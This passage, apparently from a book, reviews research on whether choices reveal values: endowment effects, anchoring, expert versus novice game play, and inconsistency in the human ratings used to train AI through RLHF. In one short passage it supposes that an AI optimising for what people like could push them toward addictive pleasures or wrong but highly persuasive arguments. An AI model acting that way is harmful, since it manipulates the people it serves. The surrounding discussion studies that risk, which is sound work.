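Self-selection cannot explain this difference. List offers two explanations besides experience. The samples were small, and people he had spent months rewarding with lottery tickets for trading may have felt that he expected them to trade with him too. The second possibility is serious, because the tickets were a fairly clear hint that he wanted them to trade.

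A trading rate near 50% also doesn't show that people got what they wanted. If all 100 people in the mug and chocolate example had tossed a coin to decide, about 50 would have swapped, and many would have ended up with the item they liked less. The test can detect a bias toward keeping things, but it can't distinguish people who follow their tastes from people who swap at random or to please the experimenter.

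Other evidence suggests that experienced traders do set selling prices closer to their values. In an earlier study, List found that experienced people demanded about $17 less than inexperienced people to give up an item, but would pay only $2 to $4 more to get one. Most of the newcomers' error therefore seems to be in their selling prices. List connects this with research in which people overestimated how much it would hurt to lose something. If newcomers are making the same mistake, selling a few things would correct it.

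He suggests using these numbers to adjust newcomers' answers in surveys:

true value = (17 × buying price + 3 × selling price)/20

A newcomer who would pay $10 for an item and demand $30 to sell it would then have a true value of (170 + 90)/20 = $13. List says the method needs much more research before anyone adopts it. The method also assumes that experienced traders' prices are the right standard, which a skeptic of the hypothesis would deny. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, discuss the same idea for surveys that inform public policy, where odd patterns in people's answers may be errors in stating their preferences rather than evidence against standard theory. The adjustment would be most useful in those surveys, but goods such as clean air have no experienced traders whose prices could serve as the standard.

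### Learning to trade or learning what one likes

In a 2004 experiment, List found that the most active sportscard traders also showed a smaller endowment effect with mugs and chocolate bars. This is evidence against the idea that they were discovering their tastes, because trading cards is unlikely to have taught them how much they like mugs or chocolate.

In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) explain this by distinguishing doubts about the goods from doubts about trading. Someone may be unsure whether she would rather have the mug or the chocolate. Or she may know which she wants but worry that the other person is cheating her, or that giving back a present would be rude. Most people buy things every day but hardly ever sell anything, so they have little chance to get over these worries. They also avoid the trades that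 would reassure them.

The working version of the article, *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"* (2009), describes the experiment, which involved 74 students in Martinique. In three practice rounds, each student received one of two small goods, such as coffee or rice, and could trade with the others. Half of the sessions allowed free trade. In the other half, students could keep a good only if they had traded for it. Afterwards, every student received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of copy paper and could privately exchange it for the other.

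After free trade, 32% swapped on average, compared with 46% after forced trade. Neither group had learned anything about DVDs or paper, so doubts about the goods should have been the same in both. Practice alone didn't seem to increase swapping. Three of the ten students who had chosen to trade at least twice swapped at the end, as did three of the ten who had never traded. These groups are tiny, and even the difference between free and forced trade was only marginally significant.

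Engelmann and Hollard conclude that people discover how they feel about trading, not which goods they like. A student new to trading who keeps her paper rather than swap it for a DVD may just not want to haggle, and may not value the paper more. If so, an economist who used her refusal to put a price on the paper would be measuring her discomfort with trading.

They consider the objection that forced trade merely taught students that the experimenters wanted them to trade. They reply that this would support their main point, since wanting to please an experimenter has nothing to do with liking paper. The reply defends the distinction between goods and trading, but not the stronger idea that forced trade helped students get what they wanted, because pressure to swap can lead people to choose against their values as easily as pressure to keep what they have.

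Plott later found support for a similar view. He and Kathryn Zeiler showed that the endowment effect depends on details such as how the experimenter hands over the goods, and that the gap between buying and selling prices disappears after enough training. Plott had originally proposed that people discover their preferences, but the participants in these experiments mostly needed to understand the procedure.

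### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Anchoring is harder to attribute to discomfort or a misunderstood procedure. In experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), MBA students first considered whether they would buy ordinary things such as wine, books and chocolates at a price derived from an arbitrary number, then stated the most they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered more, although they knew the number had nothing to do with the goods. According to Loomes and colleagues, such anchors continued to influence people's valuations in repeated markets.

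If people had stable values and markets helped to reveal them, those who started from different numbers should have ended up with similar prices. Persistent anchors are therefore more direct evidence against the hypothesis than inconsistency is. A student might offer $10 for a plain bottle of wine and $15 for a better one, and stick to both prices for months. But if she had started from a higher number, she might have offered $20 and $30. Her consistent prices show which wine she likes better, but they aren't a reliable measure of how much money either is worth to her.

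Long experience doesn't guarantee consistency either. In a 2002 study, List found that professional card dealers were prone to a "more is less" error, in which people value a set of goods less when lower-quality items are added to it. This violates dominance and is hard to explain as a matter of taste, since dealers can throw away any cards they don't want.

Experience seems to protect people somewhat from anchors. In *Anchors Away*, Alevy, Landry and List (2008) gave dealers and ordinary visitors at card shows in Virginia either an unopened pack of football cards or a large jar of peanuts. They asked each person to turn the last three digits of her social security number into a price (123 became $1.23) and say whether she would sell at that price. Then they asked for the lowest price she would accept.

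Overall, people with high numbers asked for $4.41 on average and people with low numbers $4.17, a difference that could easily be chance. Dealers showed no anchoring for either good, and visitors with a pack of cards showed none either. Visitors with peanuts seemed somewhat anchored, but the result was only marginally significant and disappeared in a fuller analysis. The clearest effect was among 14 people who had been in the card market for a year or less. Those with high numbers asked for $6.00, and those with low numbers asked for $4.49.

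This fits the idea that newcomers are easier to sway, but 14 people is a very small sample. The weak overall effect also doesn't refute Ariely and colleagues, because these people had chosen to go to a card show and were stating selling prices rather than buying prices. About a fifth also gave conflicting answers, most often by agreeing to sell at the first price and then asking for more. They seem to have been bargaining rather than stating what the good was worth to them.

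In a second experiment, 240 people took part in bargaining markets, each with 12 visitors as buyers and four dealers as sellers. They traded baseball cards on which the researchers had drawn moustaches to make them worthless outside the experiment. Each buyer received a slip stating what a card was worth to her, and each seller received one stating the lowest price to accept. Supply matched demand at $13 to $14. Before trading began, the researchers announced in some sessions that the first sale in an earlier market had been at $18, and in others that it had been at $9. The first sales then averaged $17.70 and $9.50, respectively. By the third round, prices in the two groups of sessions had nearly converged.

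Alevy and colleagues see this as a sign that anchors affect markets only briefly. But each buyer's slip stated what a card was worth to them, so the announcement could mislead them only about what others would accept, and a few rounds of haggling corrected that. A wine drinker has no such slip. Repeated bidding will teach her what other people pay for a wine, but she has to drink some to learn how much she enjoys it, and she must still decide how many dollars that enjoyment is worth.

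## Comparisons of experts and novices

Researchers can't easily tell whether practice has brought a wine drinker's choices closer to her values, but this is much less of a problem with board games. The rules set the goal, such as getting four pieces in a row, and researchers often pay players for reaching it. If novices and experts choose different moves, the difference mostly reflects competence, so researchers can work out what novices lack and which of their choices are worse as a result.

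### Planning depth and practice

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied what changes when people practice a board game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is easy to explain but has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so good players have plenty of room to plan.

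In their model, a player scores a position by counting patterns, such as three of her own pieces with room for a fourth, and giving each pattern a weight. She then imagines possible moves and replies, exploring the sequence that looks best for both sides and dropping moves that look poor. Her scores contain random error, and she sometimes overlooks a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the best sequence she has worked out, counting both players' moves.

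The researchers fitted the model to each of 40 players and used it to predict moves it had not been fitted to. It predicted 41% of these moves correctly on a 36-square board. Thirty observers tried to tell the model's play from people's and were right only 55% of the time.

Another 30 people played against computers in five sessions, at most two days apart. Their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all. They also overlooked fewer patterns. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use. On that scale, a player who is D points stronger than her opponent can expect to score

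1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. For D = 90 this is 63%, so after five sessions a typical player would take 63% of the points against her earlier self. Van Opheusden and colleagues credit 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights.

The weights people gave to the patterns did not become more accurate, and even got slightly worse. These players seem to have known from the start what a good position looks like. They lost games because they missed things on the board or didn't see where a move would lead.

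An observer can average out oversights over many games, because a player overlooks different patterns at different times. But shallow planning produces systematic error, because a player who can't see a trap three moves away will walk into it every time.

In a larger sample, 1,000 users of a phone app who had each played at least 100 games also came to plan about one move further ahead for every 100 games they played. Their weights were less accurate than the laboratory players' at first but did improve, so novices don't always start out with a good sense of what matters.

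Nobody can observe planning depth directly, so the researchers checked their measure by limiting players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. Estimated depth rose with the time allowed, as expected. But players didn't win more when they had more time, apparently because those with the most time also overlooked more patterns.

### First encounters with a game

Even in their first session, van Opheusden and colleagues' players had time for many games. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied people who had never played the game in question. The researchers made 121 two-player games by varying the board, the number of pieces needed in a row and other rules. In some games only diagonal lines count, and in others the first player to complete a line loses.

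They propose that a newcomer looks just one move ahead. She gives each empty square a score:

score = 2^a + 2^b + 2^c

Here a is the length of the longest line she would have after taking the square, counting only lines that could still win. The number b is the same length for her opponent if the opponent took the square instead, minus 0.5 because people tend to put attack before defense. The model adds 1 to a for a winning move and doesn't subtract the 0.5 from b for a move that blocks a win. The number c ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest in the center. The probability that she picks a square is proportional to exp(score), which is the choice formula with β = 1 and more than two options.

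If four in a row wins, extending the player's own line to three adds 2^3 = 8 to a square's score, while keeping her opponent from reaching three adds 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Ignoring the other terms, she is exp(8 − 5.7), or about ten times, as likely to extend her own line as to block her opponent.

To judge a game before playing it, she imagines a handful of matches between two players who both choose moves in this way. Collins and colleagues tested the model in three kinds of study:

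- In the first, people read the rules and judged a game without playing it. A group of 238 estimated who would win and how likely a draw was. The model explained 81% of the variation between games in their estimates, about as much as the noise in people's answers allows (82%). A model that searches about five moves deep explained 65%, and one that moves at random 47%.
- In the second, 302 people played each other for $0.50 a win, with one round of each game. The one-move model described their moves best in about 90% of the games.
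- In the third, 314 people watched videos of these matches and marked where the player should go next. The model again came closer to their answers than the deeper or the random one.

The one-move model fits players' actual moves less well than it fits their estimates. On average, it assigned the move a player made about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did, and about twice the probability under random play. It did worse in games where completing a line loses. Toward the end of a match, deeper models did about as well as the one-move model, perhaps because fewer squares were left to think about.

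These results suggest that newcomers pursue the goal from the first move, but mostly by looking at each move's immediate effect. They don't establish that an afternoon's practice takes people from planning one move ahead to planning five, because the two teams' models measure depth differently, and van Opheusden and colleagues warn that their players probably planned only the first few moves concretely.

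This also affects what newcomers say they would like. Another 246 people rated how much fun each game would be, again without playing. They preferred games that seemed balanced, rewarded thinking and were neither too short nor too long. Collins and colleagues could predict these ratings better from imagined matches between players who think one move ahead than from matches between players who think further ahead. Someone who has never played tic-tac-toe may imagine a lively contest, whereas an experienced player knows that it ends in a draw if both sides play well. If the newcomer picks it over another game, her choice partly reflects how she expects people like herself to play.

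### A player who seems not to care about winning

Tic-tac-toe also shows how shallow planning can mislead an observer. Suppose a woman playing for the first time has the center square, her opponent has two opposite corners, and it is her turn. The other two corners and the four edge squares are free. She judges each free square by the lines it would build for her and the lines it would block.

| Her move | Lines in which she would have two | Opponent's lines blocked | Result against a good opponent |
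|---|---|---|---|
| A free corner | 1 | 2 | She loses |
| An edge square | 1 | 1 | Draw |

The corner looks better, so she takes it and threatens to complete a diagonal. Her opponent blocks by taking the last corner. He now has three corners with two open lines between them, and she can block only one.

An observer assumes that she plays well. A skilled player who wants to win might take a corner here by accident 2% of the time, while someone who doesn't care about the result would pick one of the six squares at random, and so take a corner a third of the time. Her move multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by 0.33/0.02, or about 17. If she makes the same move in three games, the odds grow by a factor of more than 4,000. If the observer also considers that she might be trying to lose, that explains her moves even better, as it did the bowler's gutter balls.

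The observer failed to consider a player who wants to win but looks only one move ahead. Such a player always takes the corner, so this position can't distinguish her from someone trying to lose. A position where she can win immediately would distinguish them. Suppose she has two in a line and the third square is one of five still free. If she wants to win, looking one move ahead is enough to find that square. Someone who doesn't care would take it one time in five, and someone trying to lose would avoid it. If she takes the winning square in three such games, the odds that she wants to win rather than doesn't care grow by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

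An observer should therefore give the most weight to choices whose consequences a newcomer can already foresee. Programs that estimate both a person's skill and her goals could do the same if they estimated how far ahead she plans as well as how randomly she errs. Outside games, a new employee's choice of lunch on her first day is better evidence of what she values than her choice of pension, because the consequences of the lunch choice come sooner and are easier to foresee.

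### How narrow expertise is

Research on chess suggests that practice helps mostly in familiar situations, so an observer has less reason to trust an expert's choices in a new one. In *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), three players, ranging from a master to a novice, saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. The master did far better than the others when the position came from a real game, but most of this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random.

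Three players is a small sample, but later experiments confirmed the result, except that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards. The usual explanation is that a master has learned to recognize thousands of familiar groups of pieces. Each group takes up one place in memory and brings a promising move to mind. A random board has no familiar groups, so the master has to remember the pieces one by one, as everyone else does.

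Van Opheusden and colleagues similarly found that stronger players of their game were better at rebuilding the patterns that matter for winning. They suggest that quicker recognition leaves more time to plan ahead. If so, planning depth may also depend on familiar material, and an expert who moves to a new game could lose much of that depth.

### Professionals in laboratory games

Economists have tested how far expertise carries over by giving professionals games that resemble their work. One test concerns unpredictability. Goalkeepers will soon anticipate a soccer player who always aims penalty kicks to the left, so he has to vary his kicks without a pattern. In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how often a player in such a game should choose each option, an approach economists call minimax.

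Suppose two players each secretly pick one of four cards, a diamond, heart, spade or club. The first player wins if exactly one card is a diamond, or if the cards match in any other suit. Otherwise the second player wins. If the second player picks the diamond 40% of the time and each other suit 20% of the time, the first player's diamond wins 60% of the time. The first player's heart also wins 60% of the time, since it beats the diamond (40%) and the matching heart (20%). The spade and club do equally well, so the first player gains nothing by favoring any card. The first player can avoid being exploited by using the same percentages. Each player must also avoid patterns from one round to the next.

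In *Experientia docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008), Spanish professional soccer players and college students played a game equivalent to a penalty kick and this unfamiliar card game. The students did not play very close to the theory, as is usual in such experiments, but the professionals came very close. In the card game, the professionals chose the four cards 39.8%, 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4% of the time. They seemed to have transferred a skill from the field to an unfamiliar laboratory.

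*What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (Levitt, List and Reiley, 2009) repeated the games with students, bridge players, poker players at the World Series of Poker and 32 members of American professional soccer teams. None of these groups played close to minimax. In the two-card game, players should have chosen red 67% of the time. Students chose it 61% of the time and poker players only 56%, although poker players' work depends on being unpredictable. In the four-card game, 63% of the soccer players in the first role were more than 10 percentage points away from the right frequency for at least one card, compared with 5% of the Spanish professionals.

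Good players might have deviated on purpose, to exploit weak opponents. Levitt and colleagues therefore had some poker players face a computer and told them that it would exploit any deviation. The players still deviated, and won 48.5% of the rounds in the four-card game instead of 50%. At $1 a win, this cost them only about $2 over 150 rounds. They may have been unable to play better, or may not have found it worth the effort.

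The soccer players' comments suggest that most of them didn't see the connection with their work. When the researchers asked 12 of them whether the game reminded them of any other, nobody mentioned penalty kicks. The researchers asked the other 20 about penalties directly, and five saw a clear resemblance. 44% said that they always take penalties the same way. Few professionals ever take a penalty in a match, so many of these players may never have had the skill.

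Levitt and colleagues also note that their soccer players played fewer rounds, in a locker room and against teammates, which might explain the conflict. But the Spanish results have also become less convincing. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalyzed them and found that the professionals changed their frequencies during the experiment. A player who chooses the diamond 50% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second averages 40%, as the theory predicts, but an opponent could have exploited him in both halves. By this measure, the students were closer to the theory than the professionals were.

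Professionals show no general advantage in a wider comparison either. *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (Fréchette, 2014) reviews 13 studies in which students and professionals did the same laboratory task. In nine of them, the two groups responded to the situation in similar ways. When the groups differed, the professionals' behavior was more often further from what the theory predicted.

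Experts often went wrong by applying habits from work. In a 1985 experiment, nine experienced wool buyers and nine students bid for identical units of an imaginary good. Prices fell sharply during each session, so bidders could pay less by waiting. The students learned to do this and earned much more. Seven of the nine buyers said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the fall. Lots at real wool auctions vary in quality, so buyers are used to seeing prices vary and don't read much into it. The buyers earned less because of this habit, but an observer who trusted their experience might conclude that they cared less about money than the students did.

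Professionals did better when an experiment contained cues from their work. Cooper and colleagues had managers and students in China play a game about factories hiding their productivity so that the central planner won't raise their targets. When the instructions mentioned factories and "easy" or "tough" contracts instead of using neutral terms, the managers came closer to the theoretical outcome. The wording affected the students less.

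Professionals sometimes manage without a skill that outsiders assume they have. In an auction for a building contract, the firm that most underestimates the costs tends to win and then lose money, which economists call the winner's curse. In laboratory auctions, construction executives with at least 20 years' experience made this mistake as often as students did. Interviews later showed that their industry has practices that protect firms from it. The executives bid well at work because of these practices as well as their own judgment, and the laboratory auctions lacked the practices.

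Experts can also depart from the theory even when they have the skill it requires. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the better share of a prize, or let it grow and risk that the other will stop. Someone who reasons backward from the last move will stop at once. Every chess grandmaster who moved first did so in one experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, but no grandmaster did when Levitt and colleagues tried the game with chess players. Levitt and colleagues also gave their players another game that requires backward reasoning, but with a fixed total prize. About 60% played it correctly, and none of those who did stopped at once in the centipede game.

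An inability to reason backward is a poor explanation for these players' choices. They may have expected their partners to let the prize grow, or wanted both players to earn more. In other settings, an observer can likewise test a person's competence on a task where values hardly matter before interpreting a choice where they do. Fréchette is more cautious about the chess players because the results of experiments with them are hard to reconcile.

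### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuitions. Daniel Kahneman mostly studied the errors people make when they rely on heuristics. Gary Klein, who studies how professionals such as fire commanders make decisions, was more impressed by what experts can do. The two spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they agreed on most points.

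They agree that a judgment can feel the same whether it comes from real skill or from a heuristic that doesn't suit the case. Telling the two apart requires looking at the environment in which the person learned. It must contain regular cues, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them through practice and feedback. A chess player meets both conditions, since the same patterns keep leading to the same results and each game soon ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Someone who predicts distant political events meets neither condition, even after a long career.

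Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that other psychologists had anticipated much of this. In 1992 James Shanteau compared professions and found that experts tend to do well when their subject matter is stable and the task repeats, as with livestock judges and chess masters, and badly when they have to predict human behavior, as with clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler see a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under certain conditions.

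In 2001, Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" environments, where people get quick and accurate feedback, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. He illustrates a wicked environment with a physician in early 20th-century New York who was known for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between. His patients came down with typhoid because he was infecting them, and each new case made him more confident.

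These conditions were meant for judgments of fact, but they can also help with judgments about what one will like. Someone who buys coffee every morning learns within minutes whether she enjoys it, and the same beans taste much the same the next day, so her choice deserves a good deal of trust. The expectant father and the worker choosing a pension get too little feedback to learn from, and the woman who keeps buying bread gets no feedback about the fruit.

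Years of experience are therefore a poor measure of how familiar a choice is. Better measures are how often the person has seen the results of similar choices and whether the same cues still lead to the same results. The wool buyers had often seen the results of similar choices, but their cues no longer led to the same results.

### Experts as a guide to novices' values

Beshears and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts' choices. This works best if experts want the same things as novices and are merely better at getting them. That is a fair assumption in a board game, but in other settings experts may differ from novices in their values as well as their knowledge.

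Experts may choose differently from novices partly because people decide for themselves whether to become experts. Suppose 30 of the 100 people who start a wine course like bitter red wines. A year later, 24 of those 30 are still attending, but only 14 of the other 70. Now 63% of the remaining students like bitter reds, compared with 30% of the beginners, although nobody's taste has changed. An observer who inferred the beginners' tastes from the remaining students' choices would be wrong about most beginners. Fréchette raises the same possibility about Japanese fishermen who share their boats' income. Their contributions in a public goods game showed no sign of declining with repetition, perhaps because cooperative people choose to work on such boats.

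Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people over time, as van Opheusden and colleagues did, or by assigning experience at random, as List did with visitors to sportscard shows. Neither method rules out the possibility that training changes what people value. A student on the wine course may come to enjoy bitterness that she used to dislike. Her later choice is the better guide for a bottle she will drink next year, whether she discovered this taste or the course created it. But her original choice may be the better guide for a bottle she wanted to drink on the first evening.

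Researchers can't settle such questions with a game that has a set goal, because setting the goal removes the differences in values that cause them. Players may also have their own goals. Collins and colleagues let players offer each other a draw, and players refused 59 of the 142 offers. In an exploratory analysis, people were somewhat more willing to play on from a weaker position in games that people found fun. An observer who thought the players only wanted the $0.50 would count some of these refusals as mistakes, when the players may have refused because they were enjoying the game.

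## Human ratings used to train AI

People who rate an AI model's answers usually don't find out whether the answer they preferred was true or helped anyone. They therefore lack the feedback through which people become experts, like the feedback a board game player gets soon after making a bad move. Developers still use these ratings to decide how a model should behave.

### How ratings train a model

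Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually has three steps:

1. People read two or more answers to the same request and pick the better one, or give each a score.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these judgments by giving every answer a number.
3. They adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher numbers from the reward model.

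The second step usually relies on the noisy-choice formula, using an answer's score as its value. The reward model then scores answers that nobody has rated. If raters consistently favor long answers, the model will score long answers higher on new subjects too. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that adjusts the original model directly, without a reward model, but still requires the same human comparisons.

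Researchers often treat these comparisons as if they were values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define.

Many raters judge unfamiliar material. A rater may go from a greeting to a question about slavery to a request about reactor safety, and may know nothing about reactors. The task can also be new, since few people are used to scoring a paragraph from 1 to 100. Unfamiliarity matters more when people have to judge whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive than when one answer is plainly better than the other.

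### Values outside the conditions that shaped them

In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that human values may have the same weaknesses as learned models. A model trained only on daytime photographs may fail on nighttime ones, a problem researchers call distributional shift. It may also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it. Dai saw no reason to think people's values are immune to either problem. They may make sense only in a limited range of situations and produce more or less random answers elsewhere.

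AI could push people out of that range, even if it was trying to help them. It might give them so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. It might offer them pleasures they cannot resist, like more addictive versions of today's video games and social media. An AI that searches for whatever people like most could in effect be searching for adversarial examples, such as arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

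In the discussion that followed, one researcher pointed out that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is beyond their abilities, and that such reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai answered that reasoning is often wrong in the short run, and that reasoning and intuition sometimes err in the same direction. Another researcher agreed that people judge badly in some situations, but thought the remedies would be quite different from those for software.

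A third participant asked how a person's values could be wrong by their own standard. The participant argued that someone ranking two completely alien situations would be indifferent, and would need more knowledge rather than different values. Dai partly accepted this, suggesting that values apply to people's mental picture of a situation, and that people may be unable to picture a very alien one. In the terms Bernheim and colleagues use for risky choices, this would be a failure to characterize the problem. The person's choice would then be poor evidence of her values, even if those values were intact.

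Dai's argument is an analogy and includes no data about people. The video game experiment with misleading pictures supports part of it, since players did badly once familiar signs changed their meaning. But the players' goal stayed the same, so the experiment shows that a strange environment made them less competent, without testing their values. Data on human ratings are more relevant, because raters have to say what they think is good or harmful.

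### Different scores for similar material

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public datasets to see how often people contradict themselves. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models about subjects of their own choice. They scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

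Ghafouri and colleagues paired prompts with similar meanings, using a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers and comparing those lists. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, out of a maximum of 1. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

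Both percentages are hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved the same response to the same prompt. In the other 71, people were scoring different responses and may have had good reason to score them differently. The same cut-offs give a rate of 54.9% in a larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, probably also because people were scoring different responses. Most prompts in that pool drew between two and four responses.

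The 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Li and colleagues wrote eleven versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, so similar prompts can differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In 106 cases, a rater agreed with them about which prompt was more harmful and scored the two more than 15 points apart. The 35.7% figure includes these cases as inconsistent. Under their stricter count, which excludes such cases, there are 78 strong inconsistencies, or 11.6%.

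The other three pairs are more informative, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words:

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
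| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One person gave 100 to the first reactor prompt, which mentions ignoring alarms, and 0 to the second, which mentions maximizing power output. A rater who knows little about reactors may have had to judge each prompt by how dangerous it sounded.

### The same answer, scored twice

The strictest test covers cases in PRISM where the person, the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases with scores at least 15 points apart, and 35 points apart on average. They sorted the cases by hand into four groups:

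| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no real preference behind the score) | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

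The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and were making one up to be cooperative.

The 44 cases cannot show how common such contradictions are, because the researchers selected them for being contradictory. The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a preference about such material. Some of the repeats may not have been separated in time. From the second turn of a conversation, PRISM participants scored two responses from the same model together, and these can easily be identical when the prompt is "Hello". Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, possibly because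 the slider started in the middle.

### Leaving out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent raters affect what gets judged harmful. For this they used a different measure of inconsistency, which compares the spread of a person's scores within one theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the scores within the theme vary about as much as a random set would.

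Suppose a rater scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and her scores on other subjects are spread just as widely. Her ratio is then about 1, which is taken as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but she may have ranked the five prompts perfectly from harmless to dangerous. A rater who scores all five between 90 and 100 will look much more consistent, whether or not she has noticed the differences between them. So the measure may partly pick out strict raters. The more consistent half did rate the prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average.

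Removing inconsistent raters seems to reverse the majority verdict for about 11% of prompts, though Ghafouri and colleagues report 18.6%. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 prompts and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published figure matches the sum of the two, 28 of 150, but only the first 17 changes result from removing inconsistent raters. Even 11% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary requests, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift in scores is enough to change the verdict.

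### Carelessness, averaging and better models of noise

Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures. Inattention would explain the high scores for answers that only repeated the prompt, and might well explain the scores for greetings. It is a poor explanation for the reactor prompts, because careless scoring should pull both averages toward the middle by about the same amount, not leave one 15 points above the other. Either the wording influenced attentive raters, or they saw a real difference between the prompts. The second is possible, since a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

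Another objection is that errors average out when developers collect many ratings, and the three pairs with equivalent prompts suggest that they sometimes do. More than a fifth of raters gave the two app prompts very different scores, yet the averages differ by only about one point. With the reactor prompts, another thousand raters would probably just measure the gap more precisely, because the errors mostly go in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues are right that averaging can fail, but one pair of prompts is little evidence of how often it does. They acknowledge that the effect on finished models is still an open question.

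The objection they take most seriously is that developers could use better models of noise. Huang and colleagues' program, for example, estimates how often each rater picks the wrong answer or calls a tie. It uses these error rates to guess the true preference in each comparison, then uses the guesses to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training than close votes.

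This should help with careless raters. But the program assumes that every comparison has a true preference, and it has to estimate reliability from how much raters agree with each other. If three raters in five always react to alarming words, the program will tend to score those three as reliable and the other two as mistaken.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that "no preference" and "a preference that depends on the wording" need different treatment, and are not just different amounts of noise. The two do differ, but a richer model could include both. One score per item isn't enough to distinguish them. That would require the same people to judge the same material again, both with the original wording and with different wording, and most datasets don't include these repeated judgments.

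### Choices that somebody switched

People may also fail to recognize their own choices. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers ask people to choose between two things, secretly switch them, and ask people to explain why they chose the one they had rejected. Wu (2026) tried this with AI answers in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better answer from 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice.

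Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

In the original experiment with faces, people missed 87% of the switches, and in a later one on moral attitudes they missed 50 to 67%. The experiments used different materials and procedures, so the lower rate for moral attitudes doesn't show that people keep track of their moral views better than their views on AI answers because they have held them for longer. The margin of error for Wu's figure, 86 to 94%, includes the 87% for faces, so those two figures don't clearly differ.

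Someone who doesn't notice a switch may still have had a preference. A diner may have a reason for ordering one of two similar soups, yet be served the other and eat it without complaint because she has forgotten which she ordered, trusts the waiter or doesn't want to make a fuss. Wu's participants saw only one answer on the second page, with no label to remind them which it was.

Their justifications suggest that many had not lost their preference entirely. AI raters traced each of the 200 to one of the two answers where they could, with some manual checking:

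| The justification | Number |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 |
| Fitted the answer the person had really chosen | 69 |
| Fitted the switched answer | 42 |
| Was too vague to trace | 71 |

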